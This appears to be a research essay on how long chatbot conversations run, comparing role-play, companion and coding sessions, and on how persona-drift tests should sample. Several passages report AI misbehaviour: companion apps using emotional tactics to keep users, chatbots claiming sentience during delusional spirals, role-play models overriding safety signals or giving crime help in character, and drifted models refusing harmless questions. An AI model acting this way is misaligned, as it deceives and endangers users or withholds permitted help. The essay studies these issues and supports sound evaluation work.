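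Chu and colleagues removed very short transcripts, along with fictional role-play, so their medians are too high to represent all chats. Their study also included weekly conversations that researchers had arranged between volunteers and GPT-4.1, an ordinary OpenAI model given minimal instructions. These conversations also had a median of 15 turns, but a mean of only 19. The medians are hard to compare because the researchers asked the GPT-4.1 users to come back each week. Judging by the means, though, companion apps seem to differ most from other chatbots in their longest chats.

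*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) measures conversation length on the companion app Chai as the average number of user messages per session, which is the same as turns here. It treats length as a sign of engagement, alongside users' ratings and the share who come back after 30 days. A companion company therefore has a reason to want longer conversations, whereas a long coding conversation may mean that the code still doesn't work.

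These comparisons all involve different products as well as different activities. A companion app keeps one thread open indefinitely, while a general assistant offers a new chat each time, and that alone would make companion chats longer. One way to avoid this problem is to study both activities with the same model. Tao, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Role-play Dataset*, compared conversations with ChatGPT in a normal setting and a role-play setting. They labelled users' motives and how natural the model's replies were, and found that both varied widely. Comparing turn counts in a similar study would show how much of the extra length comes from role-play and how much from the app.

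### Why an average message has a long history

*Optimizing AI Inference at Character.AI*, a June 2024 company post reproduced on MinWoo Park's technical blog, reports that the average message on the site had a history of 180 messages. Because this figure averages over messages, not chats, a typical chat may have fewer than 180 messages.

Suppose an app holds ten chats, nine with 10 messages each and one with 210. The average chat has 30 messages. A message's history is the number of messages that come before it in the same chat. In a chat of 10 messages, the histories run from 0 to 9 and add up to 45. In the chat of 210, they add up to 21,945. The total for all ten chats is 22,350, so the average history across the 300 messages is 74.5.

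The average message therefore has a history about two and a half times as long as the average chat, and more than seven times as long as nine of the ten chats. The long chat contributes most of the messages, and most of those messages come late in it. In general, if chats have a mean length of m messages and a standard deviation of s, then:

average history = (m + s²/m − 1) / 2

If every chat had the same length, s would be zero and the average history would be just under half a chat. The average history gets longer as chat lengths become more unequal.

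Chats in PIPPA average about 40 messages, with a standard deviation of 145, which means the average message has a history of about 280 messages. Without one chat of 11,491 messages, that figure would be about 220. Although half of the chats have ten messages or fewer, the average message has a longer history than the one Character.AI reported.

The engineers also wrote that most chats on the site are long dialogues, but they didn't define "long", and the 180 can't show that most chats are long. If the 180 covers whole chats, the formula limits the average chat to at most 361 messages, or about 180 turns, and the average would be that high only if all chats were equally long. If the engineers counted only the history that the app still sends to the model, the real chats could be longer.

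### Who writes what

On a general assistant, the user has to open the conversation and explain what they want, which can take some effort. Gupta and colleagues found that the median opening prompt in WildChat's fiction conversations was 103 words long. A Character.AI greeting saves the user that effort and often sets up their relationship with the character as well as the scene. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) found many greetings that put female users in less powerful positions or in difficult relationships with male partners.

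The model writes more than the user in both kinds of conversation. Average message lengths in tokens are available for the three general logs:

| Log | User's message | Model's reply | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 70 | 215 | 284 |
| WildChat, first release | 296 | 441 | 737 |
| ShareChat | 135 | 1,115 | 1,250 |

Gosling and Dale also found that characters' messages in PIPPA are generally longer than users' messages, and that short messages are much more common than long ones. *ChatHaruhi* (2023), which describes a system for playing fictional characters, gives a rough idea of the length of a role-play turn. The system keeps 1,200 tokens of conversation, which its developers put at six to ten turns. That is 120 to 200 tokens a turn, about a quarter of the length of a WildChat turn or less.

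If PIPPA's turns are about that size, its average chat contains 2,400 to 4,000 tokens of new text, compared with about 1,900 for WildChat and about 5,800 for ShareChat. PIPPA's average chat has eight times as many turns as WildChat's but may have only one to two times as much text. This estimate combines figures from different systems and ways of counting tokens, so it could easily be off by a factor of two. Even so, role-play probably looks longer relative to other conversations when measured in turns than when measured in new text.

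Users also do different things with their messages. In the ShareChat and WildChat conversations that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* covers, about three-quarters of users' replies followed a claim or recommendation they could check. In 29% of those replies, or about a fifth of all replies, the user disputed the answer or asked for support for it. A language model labeled the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with it on roughly nine in ten of those it had marked as checking or challenging.

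No comparable count exists for role-play. A role-play message is usually a line of speech, an action or both. If an innkeeper character warns that the north road is dangerous, the user might pack a lantern or ask what happened to the last traveller, but has no reason to ask for a source. Many users separate actions from speech with asterisks or brackets. The card for PIPPA's frozen survival game has the welcome to the player in brackets and the narration between asterisks. PIPPA is public, so anyone could count how many of its messages use these marks.

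On some companion apps, the model asks many of the questions. Chu and colleagues estimated that, when users described inner distress, Replika was about 22 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to ask a follow-up question, and GPT-4.1 was about 30 points more likely than Replika to offer advice or practical help. These differences can affect conversation length, because a question invites another message and good advice can end the conversation. Over four weeks of use, GPT-4.1 also asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions.

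### Corrections

When code fails, the user normally reports the error in a new message and the model tries again, so each failed attempt adds a turn. On a character app, users can swipe for another reply or edit one without adding a turn.

If a programmer and a role-player each reject five replies and accept five, the programmer could end up with ten recorded turns and the role-player, who regenerates the rejected replies, with five. Users of general assistants can also regenerate replies, so the difference comes from habit as well as design. No published log appears to measure it.

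### Gaps, endings and lost text

Long gaps occur in task conversations as well. After removing the slowest 1% of replies, Yan and colleagues found that ChatGPT users took an average of 26 minutes to reply, and Grok users about 16. These averages mostly reflect people who leave and come back. In *EduWild*, the median reply took 59 seconds, but 12% of conversations resumed after a break of more than half an hour. Liu and colleagues think these were students returning to the same assignment.

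Companion chats can resume after days or weeks, but PIPPA has no record of how often that happens, because Character.AI's site didn't provide message dates. A 400-turn chat in PIPPA could have taken one weekend or half a year.

A task conversation usually has an aim and can end once the user achieves it. Yan and colleagues used a language model to identify the separate aims in each ShareChat conversation and judge whether the chatbot had met them. The median conversation had two aims on ChatGPT and Claude, and one on the other three products. The share of aims fully met ranged from 67% on Perplexity to 88% on Claude.

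A long thread on a general assistant may be a series of unrelated tasks. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* attributes ShareGPT's longest conversations to users who finished one topic and started another in the same chat. In a role-play, the character usually provides continuity even when the subject changes, as when Captain Ruiz goes from talking about the sea to talking about a leaking tap.

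Role-play often has no goal that would end the conversation once met. Some scenarios, such as a murder mystery, can be solved, but a friendship with a character can continue from one day to the next. The app may also delay the user's departure. Chu and colleagues cite an earlier audit that documented emotional tactics at the end of companion sessions.

Some evidence links romance to longer conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of people who became caught up in delusions while using chatbots. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. The analysis accounted for how far into the conversation each message came. But people already inclined to talk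 for a long time may also be more likely to express romantic feelings. These users were also far from typical, with some exchanging tens of thousands of messages within months.

In a long thread, the model may no longer receive old text. With a ten-turn limit, a system like *ChatHaruhi* would have lost all of the first ten turns by turn 21. Current models can take in far more text, so the loss usually comes much later.

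Character.AI's 2024 design saved memory another way. It limited five out of six attention layers (the parts of the model that relate each token to earlier ones) to the last 1,024 tokens, which is about five to nine turns at 120 to 200 tokens a turn. The remaining layers could still use the whole conversation that the app sent, so this is less drastic than deleting old turns. The company found no significant effect on its tests.

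Losing old text tends to harm role-play and task conversations differently. In role-play, the character card preserves the character's name and manner, but the events of the story may exist only in the chat. In a coding conversation, the model may lose track of the original requirements or an earlier version of a file, but the user often has the file on their computer and can paste it in again.

### Long threads and short restarts

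Fiction in chat logs follows at least two patterns. A user who keeps up a character for weeks builds one long conversation, while one who wants many versions of a story may start a new conversation for each, as WildChat's heaviest fiction users mostly did.

The user who asked for the time-travel romance sent one version of the prompt at 15:38 on 28 June, a longer one at 16:21 the same day, and another on 7 July. One 182-word prompt produced a 679-word story. Sometimes the user replied to extend the story, for example by giving the couple a son. On another day, the user came back to the romance thirteen times in a row.

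If those thirteen attempts had one or two turns each, the user took 13 to 26 turns in a single sitting. A single conversation of that length would be among the longest 3.7% in WildChat, but each of the thirteen would be of ordinary length.

Averaging restarted stories and character threads together can be misleading. Suppose a log contains 100 restarted stories with an average of 1.5 turns each, and five character threads of 60 turns each. The 105 conversations have 450 turns, an average of about 4.3, which is nearly three times the average for the stories and less than a tenth of the length of the character threads. A study that reports one average length for "fiction" could therefore give a figure that is far from the length of most of the conversations.

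A long thread can build up over many short sessions. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) studied people who used Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. The 10% of users with the most sessions had fewer exchanges per session than average, and the 10% with the longest sessions came back less often. Zo is older than the other chatbots here, and the pattern is only a correlation. But if companion users behave similarly, a 600-turn thread is more likely to come from thirty sessions of 20 turns than from two sessions of 300.

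### A role-play and a coding session

These two invented sessions illustrate the differences. The first is on a companion app that sends the model Captain Ruiz's character card and the latest ten turns. In the greeting, Ruiz is coiling rope on a foggy harbour wall and asks the user what she is staring at.

On turn 1, the user sits on a crate and asks about the rope. Ruiz throws her one end and tells her to tie a bowline. On turn 2, the user tries, and the knot falls apart. The model has Ruiz apologise for explaining it badly, which is out of character, so the user swipes for a new reply. In that one, Ruiz snorts and ties the knot again, more slowly. On turn 3, the user gets it right.

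On turn 4, the user hears a bell in the fog and asks whose boat it is. Ruiz says it belongs to her nephew, who is late. They light a lamp on turn 5 and wait on turn 6. The boat is still out on turn 7, when the user says she will be back tomorrow and closes the app.

The next evening, the user reopens the thread and asks on turn 8 whether the boat came in. It did. On turns 9 to 11, Ruiz quarrels with her nephew about the weather while the user tries to calm them down. On turns 12 and 13, the user mentions that her real kitchen tap is leaking, and Ruiz gruffly tells her to replace the washer. On turn 14, a mooring line comes loose, and Ruiz asks whether the user has ever tied a bowline. The model now receives only turns 4 to 13, which don't include the earlier bowline lesson, so the user edits the reply to make Ruiz remember the lesson.

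The coding session starts with no greeting. On turn 1, the user pastes in a 60-line script meant to rename photos by date, along with an error message. The model explains that some photos have no date and returns the whole script with a fix. On turn 2, the user reports that two photos taken in the same second got the same name, so one overwrote the other. The model apologises, adds a number to each name and returns the script again.

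On turn 3, the user asks whether anything else could be overwritten. The model finds one remaining problem, which occurs if the user runs the script twice, and returns a third version with a trial mode. On turn 4, the user says it works and asks how to run it on another folder. The model gives one command, and the user closes the chat 25 minutes after opening it.

The role-play has 14 turns over two evenings, and the coding session has four. If each role-play turn contains about 150 tokens, the role-play comes to 2,100 tokens. If the coding session includes the 600-token script four times and another 400 tokens of messages, it comes to 2,800 tokens, a third more than the role-play. The coding log also contains both of the model's mistakes with the file names, while the final role-play thread contains neither Ruiz's apology nor the forgotten knot.

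## What fills the longest conversations

Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of what conversations past 10, 20 or 50 turns contain in WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M or ShareChat, so for now any claim that role-play dominates the longest conversations has to rest on arithmetic and indirect evidence. Chats on character apps average far more turns than conversations with general assistants. But even if role-play also runs long on general assistants, it could be too rare there to make up most of the longest conversations.

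### The arithmetic of the tail

Suppose 5% of the conversations in a log are role-play, and 30% of those run past ten turns, compared with 2% of the other conversations. Out of 1,000 conversations, 50 are role-play, and 15 of them run past ten turns, as do 19 of the other 950. Role-play therefore makes up 15 of the 34 long conversations, or about 44%, although it is only 5% of the log.

This is an application of Bayes' rule. If p is role-play's share of all conversations, a is the fraction of role-plays that pass n turns, and b is the fraction of other conversations that do, then:

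role-play's share past n turns = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With these invented inputs, 3.4% of all conversations run past ten turns, which is close to the 3.7% that Zhao and colleagues report for WildChat.

The size of WildChat's tail, 3.7% of all conversations, also limits how much of it role-play could fill. Suh and Chang classed 3.0% of WildChat conversations as role-play. For role-play to make up half of the tail, or 1.85% of all conversations, 62% of role-plays would have to run past ten turns. This seems too high even for a character app, since half of the Character.AI chats in PIPPA stop within about five turns. If half of WildChat's role-plays passed ten turns, they would make up about 40% of the tail.

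The true figure could be much lower. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) sorts roughly 180,000 WildChat conversations into topics and puts only 827 (about 0.5%) under interactive and role-playing narratives, compared with 25,421 under scripted scenes and 20,323 under fan fiction. Even if all 827 ran past ten turns, they would make up only about an eighth of the conversations that long, assuming these are as common in the sample as in WildChat overall. Some role-play probably went under other headings, such as erotic narratives (8,304), so 827 is best treated as a minimum.

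This limit gets weaker as the threshold rises, because fewer conversations of any kind get that far. The shares then depend on how often each kind keeps going. The table's first column of shares assumes that, after turn ten, a role-play has a 97% chance of continuing at each turn and any other conversation has a 93% chance. The second assumes equal chances.

| Conversations past | Role-play's share, 97% against 93% | Role-play's share, equal chances |
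|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 44% | 44% |
| 20 turns | 55% | 44% |
| 50 turns | 81% | 44% |

If people are slightly more likely to continue role-play than other conversations, role-play could be a minority of conversations past ten turns and a large majority past fifty. Whether it dominates long conversations therefore depends on how many turns count as long.

### What the logs show

Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct measurement in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*. They took 37,845 conversations from Australian addresses in the larger WildChat release, sorted them into the categories from Chatterji and colleagues' ChatGPT study, and calculated the average number of turns for each category.

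| Category | Average turns |
|---|---|
| Tutoring or teaching | 3.13 |
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | 3.13 |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 2.96 |
| Creative ideation | 2.91 |
| Personal writing or communication | 2.57 |
| Data analysis | 1.39 |
| Translation | 1.35 |
| Creating an image | 1.08 |
| Greetings and chitchat | 1.05 |

Neither fiction nor role-play is among the five longest categories that Ma and colleagues name. Fiction accounts for more than 3,000 of the conversations, so its low average length is probably not due to chance. It also fits the habit of restarting a story instead of continuing it. Role-play is harder to judge because the release leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, which would remove much of the explicit role-play, and because Ma and colleagues charted only categories with at least 100 conversations.

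Automated traffic may also have lowered the averages. Self-expression, the group that includes role-play and greetings, was below 10% of the Australian conversations for most of 2023 and 2024 but reached 60% in June 2025. Ma and colleagues suggest that users were bringing more personal topics to ChatGPT. The rise could also have come from the group-chat bot that Hicke and Tomlinson describe in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026). Greetings averaged 1.05 turns, as one would expect from software that never replies.

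Averages can't show what the longest conversations contain. In ShareChat, a few long conversations can raise the average length well above the median. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports a median of three answer-and-reply pairs each for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, but averages of 7.5, 11.2 and 6.2. If half of the Gemini conversations have three pairs or fewer, the other half must average at least 19.

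Yan and colleagues labelled every user message in ShareChat by topic and counted the turns in every conversation, but they report topic and length separately. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* excludes 8,412 unusually long conversations, nearly a tenth of its ShareGPT data, from its charts.

Anthropic looked at Claude conversations with at least 50 user messages and found people working through psychological trauma and conflicts at work, discussing whether AI is conscious, and collaborating on creative projects, but it gave no percentages. It had already removed non-interactive stories, and it left romantic and sexual role-play out of this part of the study because they made up less than 0.1% of all conversations. That exclusion is reasonable for a study of typical use, but it means the result can't be used to test the claim about role-play. If only one conversation in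 a thousand reached 50 user messages, a category making up just under 0.1% of all conversations could in principle fill most of that group.

Conversations can also run longer than usual without any role-play. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) describes a dataset with a median conversation length of eight messages, or four turns, compared with one turn in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Nine subjects, including travel, food, business, education and health, each make up more than 5% of the dataset, and none of the nine is fiction or role-play. However, a median of four turns is still far below fifty.

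### A count that would settle it

A researcher could match the public fiction labels from Gupta and colleagues to the public turn counts of WildChat conversations and calculate fiction's share of the English conversations past 10, 20 and 50 turns. If English conversations are as long as the rest, about 21,000 of them pass ten turns.

Fiction is 34% of the English conversations, so it would have to run past ten turns about twice as often as everything else to make up half of the conversations that long. It's hard to guess whether it does, because stories are easy to continue, but the heaviest users mostly started over.

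One person could noticeably shift the count, so each user's contribution should be limited, perhaps to five conversations past each threshold, and the result given with and without the limit. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), which builds a dataset from WildChat, deals with one prolific user by removing every conversation that mentions any of four *Doki Doki Literature Club!* characters. That also excludes other fans of the game, whom a per-user limit would keep.

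The same paper reports that many users pasted earlier exchanges into their first message, apparently to get around restrictions on the service. A thirty-turn role-play continued this way looks like a new conversation with one turn. The paper finds these cases by searching the first message for speaker labels. Anyone counting long conversations could do the same and report these cases separately.

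Finally, somebody would have to read a random sample of the long conversations to separate role-play from fiction co-writing. The sample should include conversations without the fiction label, and the reader should finish each one, to catch role-play that started after the first three exchanges.

### Coding sessions

Programming is the main alternative to role-play as the content of the longest conversations, especially since the spread of coding agents. A coding agent edits files, runs commands and reads the results, often many times, before the user types again, so the length of a session depends heavily on what one counts.

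*TraceDance* (2026) gives averages for sessions with two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenClaw. *SWE-chat* (2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to have them recorded, and *Codified Context* (2026) covers 283 sessions on one software project.

| Sessions | Messages typed by people | Agent's activity |
|---|---|---|
| *TraceDance*, Claude Code | 5.8 | 23.7 agent turns, 52.4 tool calls |
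| *TraceDance*, OpenClaw | 3.3 | 13.4 agent turns, 22.2 tool calls |
| *SWE-chat* | About 13 | About 110 tool calls |
| *Codified Context* | 9.9 | About 58 agent turns |

All figures are averages per session. An agent turn is one step by the model, and a tool call is a single action, such as opening a file.

Not all the "user" messages in an agent session's log come from a person, because agent software sends the model automatic reminders and scheduled prompts in the same form. According to *TraceDance*, people wrote about 75% of the "user" messages in Claude Code and only 31% in OpenClaw. A researcher who counted every "user" message in the OpenClaw logs as human would get about three times the true number.

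Counting every entry in the log inflates the length much more. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) uses a release of the *SWE-chat* data with 5,851 sessions and 2.69 million "transcript turns", or about 460 per session. Only about seven turns per session are text responses from the agent. An average coding session would be longer than almost any role-play if every entry counted, but it is shorter than the average chat in PIPPA if only the agent's text responses count.

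The average coding session has between three and thirteen turns typed by people. That is longer than the average WildChat conversation but much shorter than Character.AI chats, which average 20 to 50 turns in two of the donated datasets. These averages don't show how many coding sessions pass 50 typed turns, and the developers whose sessions are in *SWE-chat* were early adopters who may work differently from others.

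Measured by amount of text, coding sessions are by far the longest. In the average Claude Code session in *TraceDance*, the model receives a context of 62,309 tokens with the last request. A role-play with 150 tokens per turn would need about 415 turns to reach that length.

The gap narrows when measured in tokens processed, because a long role-play re-sends its history many more times. If each agent turn is one request and the context grows steadily from nothing, an average Claude Code session processes about 740,000 tokens. A role-play that re-sends its full history would reach that total in about 99 turns, with the user typing 99 messages compared with the programmer's six. This comparison is rough and probably understates the coding session's total, because that session starts with instructions already in the context.

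Agent use also grew quickly during 2026. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. It also reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. In an earlier analysis, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works after each message. The longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. The median was about 45 seconds, according to The Decoder. A session can therefore last most of an afternoon with only a few typed turns, and a list of the longest conversations ranked by turns would miss it.

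### Support, tutoring and delusional chats

Tutoring and health advice have the highest averages in the Australian data, and emotional support appears among Claude's longest chats. In all three, each answer can raise a new question, which gives the user a reason to continue. Anthropic also noticed that long counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship. If the model starts to speak as a friend with a name and a manner, the later part of such a conversation is role-play, even though the user came for something else.

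The clearest examples of extreme length on a general assistant come from people who developed delusions while using one. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 19 people, 4,761 conversations and 391,562 messages, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The median conversation had seven turns (14 messages), the average had about 41 turns, and the longest had roughly 2,500 turns (5,067 messages). Two people account for almost half of all the messages.

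Many of these conversations began with subjects unrelated to role-play. One person discussed physics and came to believe they had invented a way to see the future. Another was brainstorming inventions, and a third became convinced they had discovered a new branch of mathematics.

But in at least four of the 19 cases, the chatbot played a character. One person was writing a screenplay, grew attached to a recurring character, and had the chatbot speak as that character. Another wrote stories about cosmology and then asked the chatbot to play a prophet. A third began with career advice and ended up planning a wedding with one of the characters the chatbot was playing. A classifier given only the first few exchanges would probably have labelled these three conversations as screenwriting, fiction and career advice.

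A classifier that received the entire conversation could still struggle to tell role-play from what people sincerely meant. After many rounds of revision to help their language model make this distinction, the researchers report that it still makes mistakes, and they recommend caution about any percentage that depends on such a model. The distinction may be unclear in the conversation itself, because a user can begin by pretending something and later come to believe it.

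These 19 people reported or showed serious harm, so we can't use their cases to estimate how common such conversations are. Their cases do show that ChatGPT conversations can run to hundreds or thousands of turns, and that role-play is only one of the ways these conversations start.

### Companion apps, general assistants and developer traffic

On companion apps, the longest conversations are role-play almost by definition, because talking to an artificial friend counts as role-play even when there is no story. It is unclear which kind of role-play runs longest. Zhang and colleagues could compare romance, support and storytelling, since they have both the content and the length of their donated Character.AI sessions, but the categories would overlap. In one of their storytelling examples, the user plays a parent and the chatbot plays a rebellious child, which could be a game or a way of thinking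 about a real family.

Role-play probably doesn't make up most conversations longer than ten turns on general assistants. It accounts for about 0.4% of ChatGPT use. If 30% of role-plays ran past a given length, they would be 0.12% of all conversations, so they could make up half of the conversations that long only if no more than 0.24% of all conversations got that far. That is conceivable at 50 or 100 turns, but very unlikely at ten. Even if role-play were undercounted and its true share were double, the limit would rise only to 0.48%.

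Heavy use of an assistant doesn't point mainly to role-play either. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* reports that programming rises from 5.1% of Bing Copilot conversations among the least active users to 8.9% among the most active, while small talk falls from 2.4% to 1.5%. Creative writing also rises, but by less than programming. However, users are grouped by how many days they used Copilot, and someone can visit daily without ever having a long conversation.

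Programming uses the most tokens in developer traffic on OpenRouter, with more than half of the total by late 2025 in the data from Aubakirova and colleagues, but people probably type more role-play messages. In the earlier estimate, role-play made up about 42% of requests and programming about 22%. If no agents were involved, people would type about twice as many role-play messages as programming ones. They would type about eight times as many if every programming request came from an agent that makes four requests for each typed message, which is roughly the ratio in *TraceDance*.

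Those ratios cover conversations of all lengths. The OpenRouter records describe single requests, and the published data doesn't show which ones belong to the same chat, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of its role-plays or coding sessions pass 50 turns. OpenRouter could find out if its customers attached a session number to each request.

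## What persona-drift tests should sample

The drift rate a test measures depends on which conversations it includes, and role-play makes up well under 1% of use on some products and nearly all use on others. The rate also depends on what counts as drift, which is harder to decide for role-play than for other conversations.

### The character and the model beneath it

A test can track whether the model stays in character, or whether it keeps to its own values and limits while playing the character. Suppose the model is playing Captain Ruiz, a former smuggler, and on turn 60 the user asks her how to get a real package past customs that week. If the model explains how in Ruiz's gruff voice, it has stayed in character but broken its limits, and a test that scored only the voice would give it full marks. If it drops the voice and says that an AI can't discuss crime, it fails only on character.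 It would pass on both counts if Ruiz growled that she doesn't train amateurs and carried on with the scene.

In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) found both failures with a single character. They had three models play the antagonist in a game, with instructions to stay menacing and in character but also to respect the player's safety signals. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma4-31B-it, overrode those signals in 58% and 62% of conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead broke character in 73% of conversations. It did so most often when players stepped outside the game themselves, so some players may have welcomed the break. The software searched for situations likely to cause failures, so these percentages don't describe ordinary play.

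Researchers can score the same behaviour in opposite ways. In *RoleCDE*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models nearly 24,000 dilemmas in which a role's values conflict with ethical ones. For example, a trade compliance officer has to decide whether to report a minor problem that would delay an urgent shipment. Twelve of the models sided with ethics more often than with the role. Lai and colleagues treat this as a weakness in role-play and train models to side with ethics less often, but a safety test would count it as a success.

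A model can also keep a character's voice while the rest of the character changes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that models playing people from the past often retract the false beliefs of their characters' eras when challenged, while still speaking in character. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models act out the rest of 40 stories and interviewed the characters along the way. The median drift in the interviews was zero, but at about one decision in six, the model without its persona held back where the persona would have pressed on. Interviews alone would not have shown how much the underlying model affected what the characters did.

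Some changes in a character follow from the story and aren't drift. If the user rescues Ruiz's nephew from a storm, Ruiz might reasonably apologise for once. *PHASE-Tree* (2026) tests whether a character's next line fits its current state in the story, using dialogue from *Friends*, *Star Trek* and other series and books. A drift test for role-play needs a similar record of what has happened, or it will count justified changes as drift.

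### Tests from 2024 to early 2026

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), which later work often cites, Li, Liu and colleagues had two copies of a model talk to each other for eight turns, each with its own instructions, such as "Always reply in French." At every turn, they copied the conversation, replaced the latest message with a test question, and used a short program to check whether the answer followed the instructions. Across 200 pairs of instructions, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own instructions and started following its partner's.

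Li and colleagues suggest that the model's attention to its instructions weakens as other text builds up. But only one of their five categories of instruction was about characters, and eight turns is a short conversation. Conversations between two models may also drift differently from those with people. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever its training reinforced most.

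*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly comparing role-play and task conversations. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of 102 turns, longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat. In half of the conversations, the user's side was an interview written by GPT-4o, with questions on topics such as the character's childhood and favourite book. In the other half, it was a series of real requests from a public dataset, such as one for a shortbread recipe.

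In the interviews, the characters became significantly less faithful to their descriptions only in the last few turns. With ordinary requests, they did so by turn 7 and never recovered. Larger models drifted less, but the difference between the two kinds of conversation remained.

In both halves of the study, however, the model plays an assigned character. The study compares Ruiz discussing her life with Ruiz explaining how to fix a tap, and includes no conversation with an ordinary assistant. For companion chats that mix the two, the result suggests that practical questions are more likely than personal ones to make the model drift from Ruiz's character. Some of the gap may also come from particular requests on the list, such as "Who made you?" and "What data can you access?". These invite the model to answer as an AI, and any such answer then stays in the conversation.

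The interviews also differ from most long role-play. Luz de Araujo and colleagues fixed the questions in advance, so the user never reacts to anything the character says, and no story develops. The conversations also contain far more text per turn. Each model's longest conversation ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, or roughly 400 to 730 turns of role-play at 150 tokens a turn. If drift depends more on the amount of text than on the number of turns, these results apply to companion chats much longer than 102 turns.

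To measure safety, Luz de Araujo and colleagues cut each conversation at several points and added questions from a safety test. Models playing a character were at first more willing to answer harmful questions than the same models without one. As they drifted out of character, they became safer, refusing more of these questions. But in the interviews they also refused more harmless questions. For example, Gemma 3, playing the witch Mary Sibley, initially answered a question about staging a massacre for a television show but refused it after 102 turns.

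In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the default assistant, the persona a model adopts when nobody gives it another. They recorded three models' internal activity in many roles and found a direction in that activity that separates the assistant from characters such as bards and ghosts. They then measured how far the models moved from the assistant in conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed close to the assistant in coding and writing conversations but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The four subjects did not include long role-play.

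Distance from the assistant persona would be a poor drift score for role-play, because a model playing a character is supposed to move away from that persona. It is at most a warning sign. Lu and colleagues found that it correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful replies on the next turn. Models were about equally far from the assistant persona when playing an angel or a demon, but gave more harmful replies as the demon.

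They also found that a model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message. A test should therefore sample the messages people actually send late in a conversation, since one painful disclosure may reveal more than fifty turns of small talk.

### Tests from autumn 2026

*RoleBreak* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the longest role-play of the newest tests, with conversations averaging about 22 turns. It tested spoken conversations with 310 roles. Annotators planned the scenarios and revised user messages drafted by a language model, adding challenges to the character and to safety. *RoleBreak* scored persona and safety separately, as a role-play test should. Even the best system first failed on persona at turn 10.4 on average, and on safety at turn 11.6.

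These averages don't show that the systems got worse over time. Suppose a system has the same 8% chance of failing at every turn of a 22-turn conversation, and a conversation with no failure counts as 22. The first failure would come at about turn 10.5 on average, even without drift. To show drift, a test has to compare failure rates early and late in the conversation on challenges of similar difficulty.

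Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took real prompts from WildChat and ShareGPT that assign a professional role, such as cardiologist. They ran each task with and without the role, and a simulated user extended it to three to five turns. The role lowered the models' accuracy on strict instructions, such as word limits, by 17 to 30 percentage points. This drop comes from assigning a role at all, so we can learn little about drift from it.

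| Test | Turns | Subject | Source of the user's messages | Long role-play? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 8 | Varied instructions, some about characters | Another copy of the model | No |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | 102 | Interviews and everyday requests, both with characters | GPT-4o and real requests | Long, but without a story |
| Lu and colleagues | Up to 15 | Coding, writing, therapy, AI philosophy | Simulated users | No |
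| Wang and colleagues | 22 on average | Spoken role-play | Scripts by annotators and a model | Moderately long |
| Ghate and colleagues | 8 | Four working roles and a game antagonist | Simulated users | No |
| Ji and colleagues | 3–5 | Tasks with and without a professional role | Adapted real prompts, then a simulated user | No |

Conversations in older role-play datasets are also mostly short. *RoleMRC* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares eight earlier datasets, whose conversations average between 1 and 15.8 turns. Tests that short match many companion chats, but not the long ones that contain most of the messages.

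None of the six tests in the table compares persona drift in real users' long role-play with drift in long task conversations, so the finding that characters drift less in role-play rests mainly on interviews.

### Strata, weights and a cap per user

The mix of conversations in a test can greatly affect the drift rate it measures. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examines 449 sessions with an assistant for older adults. Overall, the assistant drifted from its intended job in about 10% of its replies. In sessions on physical wellness, the rate rose from 3% at the start to a peak of 38% about two-thirds of the way through. In sessions about the user's past, it never exceeded 6%.

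A persona-drift test can divide conversations into groups and sample each group separately. The groups should be based on both use (such as role-play, co-writing or programming) and length. Companion chats without a plot should have their own group, because everyday requests seem to make a model drift from its character faster than talk about the character does.

Simple random sampling would find too few long role-plays. At ChatGPT's 0.4%, a sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about four role-plays of any length. If one role-play in twenty passed 50 turns, collecting 150 that long would take about 750,000 conversations. Oversampling solves this, but the raw average of the results then describes the sample instead of real traffic. Weights correct for this:

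weight = real share / sample share

If a stratum is 2% of real traffic and 20% of the sample, each of its conversations gets a weight of 0.1.

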